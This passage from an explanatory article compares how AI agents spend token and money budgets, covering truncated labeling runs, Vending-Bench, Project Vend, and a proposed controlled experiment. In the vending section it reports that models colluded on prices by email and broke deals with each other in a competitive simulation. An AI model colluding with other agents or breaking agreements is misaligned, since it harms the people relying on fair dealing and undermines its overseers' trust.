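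The score depended only on the quality of the labels, and unspent tokens added nothing to it. An ideal agent with this objective would keep spending as long as it could improve the result, and would save a rough answer early in case it ran out. Some actual agents ran out with no answer saved, while others stopped too soon. In 39 runs, the agent declared itself finished before the tokens ran out. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite once read the first 49 lines of a file, mistook them for the whole job, and stopped with almost 4.95 million tokens left.

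Sonthalia and colleagues then repeated the 21 runs that had hit the limit. They stated the same budget but let the agent exceed it. Some results improved greatly. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Claude Opus 5's average score for detecting AI-written text rose from 0.71 to 0.93, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 0.50 to 0.80. But 47 of the 60 runs still fell clearly short of what the same model achieved when it judged items one at a time, compared with 48 before.

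Part of the improvement may be luck. The researchers repeated only runs that had hit the limit, and more than a third of those had delivered nothing, so a second attempt would probably have done better on average even with the limit in place. Repeating the same 21 runs with the limit still on would have shown how much of the gain came from removing it.

### Simulated businesses scored on profit

An agent that runs a business for profit has a surplus objective, because each dollar it spends on stock lowers its score until it sells the goods. Vending-Bench, from the AI testing company Andon Labs, puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending machine. In the original version, The Decoder reported, the agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. Its successor, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year. According to Epoch AI, the score is the agent's money balance at the end of that year,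 averaged over five runs. The agent therefore gains by having money left over, unlike a US federal agency at the end of its fiscal year.

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, in a version of the simulation with competing machines. The balance doesn't measure how much the agent spent, since an agent that buys $5,000 of stock and sells it for $16,000 makes the same gross profit as one that buys $50,000 of stock and sells it for $61,000. The models also discussed prices with each other by email, so the result reflects bargaining as well as purchasing.

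The Decoder put the agent's token use at around 25 million for a run of the original version. If the balance leaves out the price of those tokens, the agent has a reason to be careful with stock but no reason to use fewer tokens.

In *Project Vend*, Andon Labs and Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It was instructed to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Neither the shop nor the simulations included a matching agent with a different goal, such as maximizing sales from the same starting money, so the results don't show how much the profit objective restrained spending.

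### The missing comparison

To isolate the effect of an objective, researchers have to change nothing else. The table shows what each experiment changed.

| Experiment | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Ramp, meter | Information about the budget |
| Ramp, efficiency grading | The stated objective |
| Nabi and colleagues | Information about the budget, and whether a cap applied |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues, tracker | Information about the budget, and advice on spending |
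| Wu and colleagues, budget test | The size of the budget |
| Lin and colleagues | Nothing that affected the agents' work |
| Sonthalia and colleagues, repeated runs | Whether the limit ended the run |

Only Ramp's efficiency grading fits, but Ramp published no figures for it. Zhang and colleagues came close. They told some models the price of each search and others only the limit, but kept the limit the same throughout.

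A fuller experiment would give one model the same tasks under three different instructions: get the best result within the budget, maximize the result's value, stated in money, minus its cost, or produce a result that meets a set standard. The prices and the meter would be the same in every version, and the prompts would be similar in length, because Nabi and colleagues found that even an irrelevant sentence can change the outcome.

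Each version would also need to be tested with at least two budgets, because two agents with different objectives may both use up a small budget and differ only when given a larger one. The tasks should reward partial progress. If a task is either finished or unfinished and the agent can tell which, every agent that finishes it has the same reason to stop.

Some runs should tell the agent the probability that further work will succeed, as Ramp did for its controllers. If agents responded to the objective only when given this probability, the problem would be that they estimate it poorly on their own. If they ignored the objective even with the probability, the instruction would have failed to change their goal.

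The experiment would need many runs, but it would still be practical. If identical runs vary in cost as much as they did in Bai and colleagues' data, a rough calculation suggests that about 200 runs for each combination of objective and allowance would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent difference in spending. About 50 would be enough for a 20 percent difference. Nabi and colleagues ran 544 for each of their five main conditions.
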